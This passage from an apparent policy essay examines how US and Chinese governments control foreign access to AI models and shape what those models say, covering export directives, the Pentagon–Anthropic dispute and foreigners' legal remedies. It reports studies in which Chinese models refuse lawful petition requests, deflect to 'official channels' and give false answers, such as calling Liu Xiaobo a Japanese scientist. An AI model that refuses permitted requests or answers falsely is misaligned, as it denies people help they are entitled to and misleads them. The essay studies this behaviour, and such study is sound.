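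Conner listed several unknowns, including whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up on 4 October, may lead to clearer rules. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on matters including standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

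On 3 December, members of the task force met companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. They set dates for hiring external auditors and adopting internal controls, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported. None of the reported milestones covered who gets new models.

### The bar on British testers

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous abilities, often before release. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, calls it the best-funded government agency that does this regularly. Users in other countries may also benefit if the institute finds a fault and the developer fixes it.

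In late September the White House asked American developers to stop sharing unreleased models with the institute. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its new model, Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration's position was that the United States should test the models first because their developers are American, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

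The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment. But the next day Narayan said in a speech that Britain would keep its access to the most powerful models before release.

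An official British statement confirms the restored access, but the evidence for the original bar comes from press reports, which differ on how strong it was. Bloomberg wrote that the administration "told" the companies to withhold their models until American authorities had found them secure, while Reuters, relaying The Telegraph, called it a request. No published legal order compelled the companies to comply.

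Britain got its access back within weeks because a minister could lobby Washington directly. Kenya's government has less influence, and an individual user has none. Even Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, telling Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Requests that companies could refuse

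Developers could lawfully have refused these requests, but refusing was risky. The Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to switch off two models when officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. HSF Kramer warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to skip the voluntary review, and suggests that negotiating may get faster results than suing.

According to the same firm, Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but the government imposed the controls anyway. So a developer may comply in the hope of making a shutdown less likely, without knowing how much compliance will help.

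Companies also have ordinary reasons to comply. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The government is also a large customer. Executives may simply agree with a request, and Anthropic had already limited Mythos by its own choice. Compliance alone is poor evidence of coercion, but Altman's message makes it hard to believe that OpenAI would have delayed GPT-5.6 without being asked.

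How hard a company resists probably also depends on how much it would lose by complying. OpenAI lost sales while it kept GPT-5.6 from the public, so it had a reason to press for a quick release. A developer loses much less by withholding a model from British testers, and according to Kommersant, Politico reported that the companies did not object to that request. Foreign users therefore can't rely as much on a company to resist Washington when the company has little to lose.

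Of the four conditions for domination at one remove, dependence is weaker here than in a cutoff. Command is strong, since officials can get results with a phone call. A phone call also leaves less to challenge. Legion Legaltech could sue over the June directive, whereas a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 had only a company's decision to delay its own product to challenge.

### The case for review

Officials had good reason to worry about Mythos. In tests it found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to AI Law Wiki. If everyone gets such a model on the same day, attackers can start looking for vulnerabilities as soon as defenders do. A short head start lets defenders fix some of them first, and when they fix a widely used browser, the programmer in Bengaluru is safer too.

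Officials also have to act quickly, because developers release new models every few months. Without a law written specifically for holding back dangerous models, they can only ask the developer for help or use existing tools such as export controls. The request over GPT-5.6 was milder for foreign users than export controls.

These are reasons to review models, but not to review them informally. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Congress to create an independent agency that would review models for 30 days before release and publish unclassified findings. In an emergency, the agency could take 72 hours to check a specific claim and then impose a temporary restriction. A written determination would be due within 30 days, and the courts would provide review. The agency could match the remedy to the problem. For example, a narrow jailbreak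 might lead only to a patch and monitoring.

The existing American testing centre could not do this job. Rasser says it has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, while its British counterpart spends about ten times as much. He thinks other governments might eventually recognise American reviews, and that allies would trust a process that publishes its findings more than one that depends on which executives can reach which cabinet secretary.

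### The case against the current system

Critics from both parties object that nobody outside the government knows the standard. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, according to Fortune (2026). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico it was an "almost vibes-based system," as quoted by PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, including the failure to hire experts.

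Some secrecy is defensible, because a developer that knew the government's exact tests could train a model to pass them without making it any safer. But Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the tests classified while publishing a rough threshold of computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review. The same approach could work for trusted partners, because an agency can publish what applicants must show without revealing how it investigates them.

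The other main objection is that the government could play favourites. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic one, or that holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. Nobody has documented such a case, but outsiders would struggle to detect one under a secret system, and the administration's feud with Anthropic makes the worry more plausible.

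Secrecy can also favour large companies even if no one intends it to. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the framework's preview. A small developer may have to decide whether to take part in a review before seeing its terms.

The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern, that the review may be too weak. Developers can decline to participate, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may not be enough to find a model's risks. The current system could therefore delay harmless models and still miss dangerous ones.

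### Registration in China

China has had a published system of pre-release checks since 2023. Under Article 17 of its Interim Measures for generative AI services, a company must pass a government security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The assessment also enforces China's content rules. By April 2025 the internet regulator had registered 346 services, according to Hogue-Spears. Baidu launched its Ernie Bot chatbot 16 days after the measures took effect, so the process need not be slow.

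Hogue-Spears argues that Chinese companies can plan around these rules because they know what to submit, while American companies have to guess. He has a point about the procedure, but "public opinion" is a broad category, and companies can't tell from a published list of documents how officials will judge what they submit.

The rules also have little effect on which models foreigners get. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research and internal tools. If a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, the Nairobi office can download them without waiting for a chatbot to be registered in China. Registration might still affect the office indirectly if the developer trains the same model to satisfy Chinese officials before publishing it.

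Limits on foreign access would matter much more. Hogue-Spears reports that in mid-2026 China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. He does not report any resulting ban, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 that July. If Beijing does tighten control, he expects it may prefer hosted services it can monitor over weights anyone can download. But Beijing has a strong reason to hesitate, because open weights have helped Chinese models spread in poorer countries.

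The Chinese government is no more open than the US government about its say over which customers get new models. Its published rules mainly concern what people in China may use, while officials discuss foreigners' access with companies in private. If officials stopped companies from releasing the weights of new models, the office would be left with the model it already had.

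## Government pressure on what models say and refuse

Chinese developers have to satisfy officials before they offer a chatbot to the public at home. If someone in Nairobi uses the same model, the Chinese government has had some influence over the answers she gets, even though nobody has cut off or delayed her access. The American government can also influence answers, but its legal means are weaker.

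### From a rule to an answer

A government that wants chatbots to avoid a subject, such as a banned protest movement, needs a way to pressure their developers. It can pass a law about what models may produce, set conditions on the models it buys, or threaten a company that won't cooperate. The developer's staff then turn the demand into a policy, with lists of topics and examples of acceptable answers. If the demand is vague, they have to guess how far it extends, and allowing too much may be far riskier for them than forbidding too much.

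Engineers can apply the policy at several points. They can remove documents about the movement from the training data, so that the model learns little about it. They can *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on examples of the answers the developer wants, including polite refusals. They can add a line to the system instructions. They can also add a *filter*, a separate program that blocks certain questions or deletes certain answers.

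The choice matters to users abroad because training and fine-tuning change the weights, and those changes carry over to every copy of the model. System instructions and filters stay on the developer's servers and affect only the hosted service, and the developer can vary them by country. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that restrictions built into the weights can therefore affect people far outside the state's jurisdiction, even though the state never deals with them.

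### China's content rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which also require companies to register their services, took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". It also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms "the nation's image" or undermines social stability. A company could reasonably worry that a frank answer about almost any Chinese scandal would fall under one of the last two bans.

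The Measures also require companies to ensure that their training data is lawful and to prevent illegal content by screening and retraining their models, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a peer-reviewed 2026 study by Pan and Xu. Violations carry penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the mandatory registration, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

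The internet regulator checks whether companies comply. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of specialised teams that audited models, mainly to see whether they responded appropriately to politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025, the regulator also ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. It reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that firms including 360 had improved the software that recognises and blocks politically sensitive or pornographic content.

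The regulator's account of its own campaign is unusually direct evidence that official pressure led companies to change both training data and filters, though the regulator has a strong incentive to exaggerate its success. Studies of the models' answers can't provide this evidence because they cover only the final output, not how companies produced it.

### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The questions came from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most models every question in 100 separate conversations. They questioned every model in Chinese, and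 all but Ernie Bot in English too.

In Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time, and GPT-4o never refused.

The Chinese models' answers were also shorter, even excluding refusals, and some were false. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they failed to convey the key facts, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. This gap is less consistent than the gap in refusals, since two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, had rates of about 8%. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

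Most of the models in that study date from 2023. In a September 2026 preprint, Liu and colleagues tested newer ones, including DeepSeek, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They wrote requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen who wants help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as criticising a policy or organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows the share of these 216 English requests that the models refused.

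| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The task is the same in both cases, so a general reluctance to discuss politics can't explain the drop from 86.1% to 24.0%. Kimi, for example, wrote a practical framework for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

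The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests that involved mobilising other people, compared with 32.6% of those that only expressed a view. They still refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. This resembles what political scientists have found on Chinese social media, where censors often leave criticism alone but remove posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than the censors, however, and refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone.

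The results for foreign democracies are the relevant ones for a Kenyan who wants to petition the city government in Nairobi. The Chinese models refused about a quarter of those requests, and the American models refused none. I put little weight on that comparison. The foreign cities included Washington and Atlanta, and the models might treat a request about Nairobi differently. Liu and colleagues also compared the two groups of models on a separate set of harmful requests, some political and some not, and found no statistically significant sign that the Chinese models were especially strict about politics. The estimated difference disappeared when they left out two of the American models. Their evidence that Chinese models treat China differently from other places is much stronger.

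### Chinese models run outside China

These experiments mostly tested models through their developers' services, so filters in those services could have caused some of the refusals. Other researchers have run the model weights themselves.

In early 2025 the China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, tested DeepSeek's R1 for "guidance", the Communist Party's term for shaping opinion by stressing some facts and drowning out others. It found guidance in DeepSeek's app, on the servers of the American firm Hugging Face, and on the project's own computers, where it ran smaller versions that others had advertised as "uncensored".

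In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and reported that DeepSeek's echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The underlying rates are lower than that ratio may suggest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. TechRepublic concludes that the pattern is probably built into DeepSeek's weights, since anyone can run them locally.

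Language made an even bigger difference with Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot. CAISI found that it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These percentages aren't comparable with the DeepSeek figures, because CAISI had by then enlarged its set of questions. Still, a Kenyan who writes in English probably sees far fewer of these talking points than a Chinese speaker in Singapore.

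*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports the opposite. Its testers gave three Chinese chatbots over 100 prompts on about 30 topics, and the English, French and Japanese answers were almost identical to the Mandarin ones. Both results may be right. A company's own chatbot uses filters and system instructions as well as the model's weights, and a filter can block a subject in any language. The testers may also have chosen more sensitive topics than CAISI did.

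CAISI is not a neutral judge. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and nine months later his department cut off foreigners' access to two American models. CAISI also measured agreement with the Chinese party line but not with official American positions, so its scores can't show whether American models favour those. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. I still think the basic finding is sound, because researchers outside the US government have found the same tendency using other questions and methods. Pan and Xu disclose that they own shares in American technology companies, but they have published their questions and data for others to check.

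Retraining can weaken the effect but doesn't always remove it. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, examined Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained for their own market, and found that some still gave answers that were politically correct by Beijing's standards. A Japanese customer using one of those models would get answers that officials in Beijing had influenced, even though the provider was a Japanese company operating under Japanese law.

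New versions can also be stricter than old ones. In June 2025 the China Media Project reported that when it asked sensitive questions in Chinese, DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers 52% of the time, but R1, released soon afterwards, did so only 30% of the time. A May 2025 update to R1 often replaced its long discussions with short template answers that read like party statements.

### Training data and developers' own choices

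Chinese officials may have little to do with what Chinese models say and refuse. Developers there train on a lot of Chinese text, from which decades of censorship have already removed sensitive material, and their staff may have their own views about what a chatbot should discuss.

Results from American models lend this some support. Liu and colleagues found that American models refused 22.9% of requests about China but almost none about other places, though no American law requires this. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which asked models from several countries about political figures, found that Claude and GPT refused more often when the prompt was in Chinese. It also cautions that a model may refuse simply because it lacks information about the politician.

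Text from Chinese state media has also ended up in American models. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that searched for such text in a public collection of training data. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, at rates between 3% and nearly 10%, and GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The Chinese government can therefore influence what an American model says without giving anyone an order. Beijing has no command over OpenAI or Anthropic, so this isn't domination at one remove, though the distinction may not matter to a reader in Taipei.

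Pan and Xu offer three replies. If training data were the main cause, they argue, the same model should behave very differently in Chinese and in English, since it was trained on different texts in each. They found that language made some difference, but much less than the model's country of origin. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that Chinese models aren't just worse or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model in the study released before the Measures took effect, also refused far less than the others.

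The last two replies are weaker than they look. Censors have removed sensitive subjects from the Chinese internet, so a model that merely learned from censored text would also do worst on those subjects. ChatGLM is a single model, and its academic origins might explain its openness, as Pan and Xu acknowledge.

The petition experiment seems to me better evidence. Kimi explained how to organise a petition in Canada but refused to do so for a Chinese city, and a lack of information about Chinese protests doesn't account for that refusal. Liu and colleagues also asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. The three models that completed this task classified 95.2% of the purely critical requests correctly, as not mobilising anyone. These models had therefore been trained, deliberately or not, to refuse requests they could classify correctly.

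Pan and Xu say their designs can't establish that regulation caused the refusals, and so do Liu and colleagues. But a law demands such refusals, audits check for them, and a regulator has described companies changing their models in response. This evidence makes it very likely that the rules explain part of the difference, though nobody can say how much. Training data isn't really a rival explanation, because the Measures regulate training data, and BaiChuan changed its sources during the campaign.

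The extra caution is partly the developers' own choice, since no published rule requires a model to refuse 42% of mild criticism. But a company that refuses more than it must, because it can't predict what will anger the regulator, is behaving much like a slave who watches his master's moods, so its choice is evidence of the government's power over it.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States has no equivalent of Article 4, and the First Amendment would make one very hard to defend in court. But the federal government is a large customer and can set conditions on what it buys.

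On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* means a model should prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. *Ideological neutrality* means a model should be nonpartisan, and its developer should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its main example of an ideology to keep out. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor must pay for the model's removal.

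In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on how agencies should put the principles into contracts. Under the guidance, agencies should ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions. The order lets a vendor meet the transparency requirement by disclosing its system instructions, specifications or test results, and discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights. If vendors published this material, the programmer in Bengaluru would also benefit, because she could see some of the instructions her model receives.

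A purchasing condition like this is much weaker than China's law. A developer that dislikes it can give up federal sales and keep all its other customers, whereas a Chinese company can't lawfully offer a chatbot to the Chinese public unless it follows the Measures. The order also covers only what agencies buy, so a developer could sell them an adjusted model and leave its public model unchanged.

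Whether developers do that depends largely on cost. Giving customers different system instructions costs little, but training a separate model is expensive, so a company that had to fine-tune its model to satisfy federal buyers might give everyone that version. "Ideological neutrality" is also vague enough that a cautious company could go further than required, as Chinese companies seem to do with social stability.

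To show that the order changed what foreign users read, someone would need to ask the same political questions of a developer's public models from before and after July 2025, and rule out other causes of any change. Scores that companies publish about their own models can't show this. According to Fortune, Anthropic has reported that Claude scored 94% on a test of political even-handedness. But Anthropic designed the test, and a company with customers on both sides of politics would want a high score whether or not the US government had asked for one.

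### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department has used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the department did with the model.

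In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems, and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The judge later observed that using the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.

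Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it, even for non-military work. Formal letters followed in early March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the department had never before applied the supply chain risk label to an American company.

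The government went beyond setting a condition on its own purchases by trying to drive away Anthropic's other customers, which turned a disagreement over terms into a punishment. The judge in California, who ruled on 27 August, accepted that the department could choose any AI vendor. If it had simply bought from another one, Anthropic would have lost little more than a contract worth up to $200 million. But the judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied the company a fair process, and made a designation that went beyond what the law allowed. The only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials produced after two of the three actions it was meant to justify.

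Anthropic lost its challenge to the department's other designation, made under a second statute. It had to bring that challenge in a different court, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

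The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the second statute concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" and so didn't require a bad motive. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that a future Claude would refuse tasks that the contract allowed.

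This reasoning could apply to almost any developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic similarly argues in its request for a rehearing by the full court that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. If the ruling stands, a company that sells to the Pentagon will have a new reason to train its models to refuse fewer requests.

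Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

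For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The damage is also smaller than Hegseth's announcement implied. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers told the California court that the designation at issue there would let contractors keep using Claude for other customers.

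The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far officials will go in threatening a developer whose restrictions get in their way, though the Pentagon never asked Anthropic to change what Claude tells the public, including users abroad. It also shows that a developer can refuse and survive, at least with a court willing to help. But Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns, and a threat against one company may be enough to discourage the rest from objecting.

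The surveillance limit that Anthropic defended did little for foreign users, because it covered only surveillance of Americans. If an intelligence agency collected the programmer's chats, the limit would not have stopped analysts from using Claude to sift through them. Anthropic understandably drew the line there, since it was worried about a government turning AI on its own citizens. The limit on autonomous weapons is not restricted to Americans, and most of the people it might protect presumably live abroad. But nobody in the dispute represented the programmer, and a complete victory for Anthropic would have left her as exposed to American surveillance as before.

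### Whether users can discount the bias

People read newspapers with known loyalties and make allowances for them. A user who knows that DeepSeek is Chinese can do the same by asking it for help with code and going elsewhere for the history of Tibet. She can even treat an open refusal as a sign that there is something to look up. This is probably good enough for many users. Most of the questions in these studies concern Chinese politics, which has little to do with matters such as an eviction letter in Nairobi.

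Pan and Xu note that a blocked web page is obvious, whereas a chatbot replies with an apology, an excuse or a false statement, any of which a user may take at face value. If a chatbot says Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese nuclear scientist, someone who knows who he was will spot the error, but someone who had never heard of him may believe it. The people who most need the information are plainly the least able to notice the censorship. Pan and Xu measured the chatbots' answers and not how readers interpreted them, so they haven't shown how often people are fooled.

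Deflection is also hard to spot, because a user might mistake it for cautious advice. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers to the political requests avoided the task without openly refusing it, for instance by recommending official channels. In English, about 2% did.

The boundaries can also be in unexpected places. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency of models from ten companies linked to China, found subtle guidance on religion and culture, well beyond the best-known forbidden topics.

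Users also need to know what a source is before they can discount it. The Swedish agency warns that Europeans could be using a Chinese model inside a European product without being told. Pan and Xu mention similar concerns about GeoGPT, a tool built on Alibaba's Qwen for geologists, who have no particular reason to wonder about the politics of their software.

Even a well-informed user can't easily tell which answers to distrust. If 5% of a model's English answers on sensitive subjects repeat misleading claims, she can ignore everything it says about China, which means missing a lot of accurate information, or check every answer, which takes up the time she hoped to save. She would catch a false biography of Liu Xiaobo by asking a second model from another country, but only if she had some reason to check it.

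## Whether foreign users can check the home state's power

A user can catch a false answer about Liu Xiaobo by asking a second model, but she can't stop the government behind it from influencing the first. The power governments hold over her through AI companies is arbitrary if the people subject to it don't control it, and republican theorists disagree about what kind of control would be enough. Their disagreement matters in practice for users abroad, because American law gives foreigners some protection but they have hardly any say in it.

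### Three tests of arbitrary power

Pettit's test is who controls the power. As Aytac explains, Pettit thinks people must determine the direction their government takes, not just influence it. They do this partly through elections and partly through *contestation*, which means challenging a decision before a body that must answer and can change it. Officials who expect challenges start to offer reasons that their opponents could accept, and in time they stop considering some policies because nobody could defend them.

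People can influence a developer without being able to control it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it told users when a safeguard passed their question to a weaker model, unless the safeguard was there to prevent distillation. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), AI researchers objected, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too. But the researchers could not have forced Anthropic to respond if it had ignored them.

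In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, Lovett calls power arbitrary to the extent that it is not constrained from outside by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. It doesn't matter who wrote them. A Kenyan who can read an American rule and rely on officials to follow it can plan her work around it, even though no Kenyan voted for it. A foreign government can therefore pass Lovett's test much more easily than Pettit's. But a racist law also passes the test if officials apply it exactly as written. Defenders of the test reply that such a law is unjust for other reasons.

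Lawyers often apply a different standard. A home state may regulate its own firms for security, even when this disadvantages foreigners, if it gives reasons and goes no further than the danger requires. Christakis judges the June directive in roughly this way. He points out that European governments would also have come under pressure to act on a credible warning about a model's safeguards. But he objects to sorting users by nationality. He cites a former American official, quoted in the New York Times, who called it "absurd" to allow exports of advanced chips to China while barring Canadians in the United States from using a model.

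This standard is an incomplete test of domination. A kindly master can meet it by giving his slave reasons for every order and never punishing him more than necessary, but he still dominates the slave. The standard covers how a government uses its power, so it limits the power itself only if somebody outside the government can enforce it.

The three tests can lead to different conclusions about the same law. Suppose Congress barred foreigners from using any model that scored above a published threshold on a cybersecurity benchmark, and let a court check that officials applied the threshold correctly. This power would not be arbitrary on Lovett's test, because the legal-aid office in Nairobi could look up a model's score before relying on the model. It would still be arbitrary on Pettit's test, because Americans could lower the threshold the next year and Kenyans would have no say. Someone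 concerned with proportion would ask why the law excludes an office that writes letters to landlords, and would probably want licences for harmless users.

Now suppose officials kept the mark secret, but gave the office written reasons before cutting it off and let an independent tribunal hear its objections. Lovett could complain that the office could not know in advance where it stood. Pettit would be more satisfied than before because the office could contest the decision, though it would still have no part in making the rule.

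The June directive fails all three tests. It gave foreigners no hearing, and it covered all of them, whatever they were doing. Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis, and that it does not make "is-informed" letters public.

Pettit's test may be too strict for governments to meet. In July 2023 India banned exports of most non-basmati white rice to hold down prices at home, and the ban raised rice prices in West Africa. If everyone a law affects must share control of it, Indian officials would have needed the agreement of shoppers in Benin, and no government could work like that. It is more realistic to require that foreigners be able to contest a government's decisions, since a government can hear their objections without giving them a vote. This requirement is more urgent when the government can reach people more directly and when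 they can less easily turn elsewhere.

### Votes and constitutional rights

The programmer in Bengaluru can't vote in American elections, and federal law forbids her to give money to an American candidate. She can write to a senator, but the senator has no electoral reason to reply. Her best hope in Congress is that enough Americans want the same thing she does. Many did in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched off the models for them too. Most Americans don't share her aims on section 702, the surveillance law, because the argument over it is about Americans' messages.

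American courts hear foreigners' cases, but a foreigner needs a right that the court will enforce. In 1986 American drug agents and Mexican police, without an American warrant, searched two houses in Mexico that belonged to René Verdugo-Urquidez, a Mexican citizen already in custody in California. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not apply to the searches. Chief Justice William Rehnquist read the amendment's phrase "the people" to mean those who belong to the national community or have a sufficient connection with it.

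The decision leaves the programmer a little room to argue that it doesn't cover her, because it concerned houses in Mexico and her chats may be on a server in Virginia. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who joined the majority, relied partly on the difficulty of getting a warrant for a search abroad, and a judge can easily issue one for a server in Virginia. But in a 2016 case about collection under section 702, the federal appeals court for the western states decided that the target's location mattered, not the place where the government obtained the data.

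In 2020, the Supreme Court took a broader view of when foreigners lack constitutional rights. A 2003 law required groups that received American money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy against prostitution. The Court had already held that this condition violated American groups' freedom of speech, and those groups wanted the same protection for their legally separate foreign affiliates. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, the Court refused to extend it by five votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called it long settled that foreign citizens outside American territory "do not possess rights under the U. S. Constitution", with a possible exception for places under complete American control. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, denied that the Court had ever settled such a sweeping rule.

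After that decision, the programmer could hardly bring a free-speech case over official pressure on what Claude tells her. An American user could try, but causation would be hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court turned away social media users who said that officials had pressed platforms to suppress posts, because the users couldn't show that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the alleged harm. A chatbot user would find this even harder to show, since she rarely knows what the model would have told her without the pressure.

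### Export decisions and ordinary review

Most lawsuits against American agencies don't depend on the Constitution. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires agencies to announce proposed rules and consider comments, and it lets courts cancel decisions that lack a reasonable basis.

Foreign companies have used this law successfully, even in national security cases. In January 2021 the Defense Department listed the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. One of the department's reasons was that Xiaomi's founder had received a Chinese government award for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Xiaomi sued in Washington. In March a judge found the department's reasoning too weak and blocked the listing, and in May the department dropped it.

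The Nairobi office could not follow Xiaomi's example if an export order cut off its access to its model. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's actions under it from the 1946 Act's rules on notice, comments and judicial review. A sensible argument for this exemption is that buyers of goods who heard a control was coming would stock up before it took effect. The argument applies less well to a hosted model, which users can't store, though someone trying to distil the model might rush to collect its answers.

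Anyone directly harmed by an export decision can appeal within the Commerce Department, where an under secretary makes the final decision. The June 2026 letter came from the commerce secretary, who is the under secretary's superior.

A court can still strike down an export order that violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute. The constitutional argument is of little help to foreigners abroad. They can in principle argue that an order exceeds the statute, but in 2025 the Supreme Court limited such claims to cases where an agency has acted entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition. The Court compared these claims to a Hail Mary pass, a long, desperate throw in American football. Lawyers disagree about whether the June directive was lawful, and under such a narrow test the government might need only an arguable legal basis to win.

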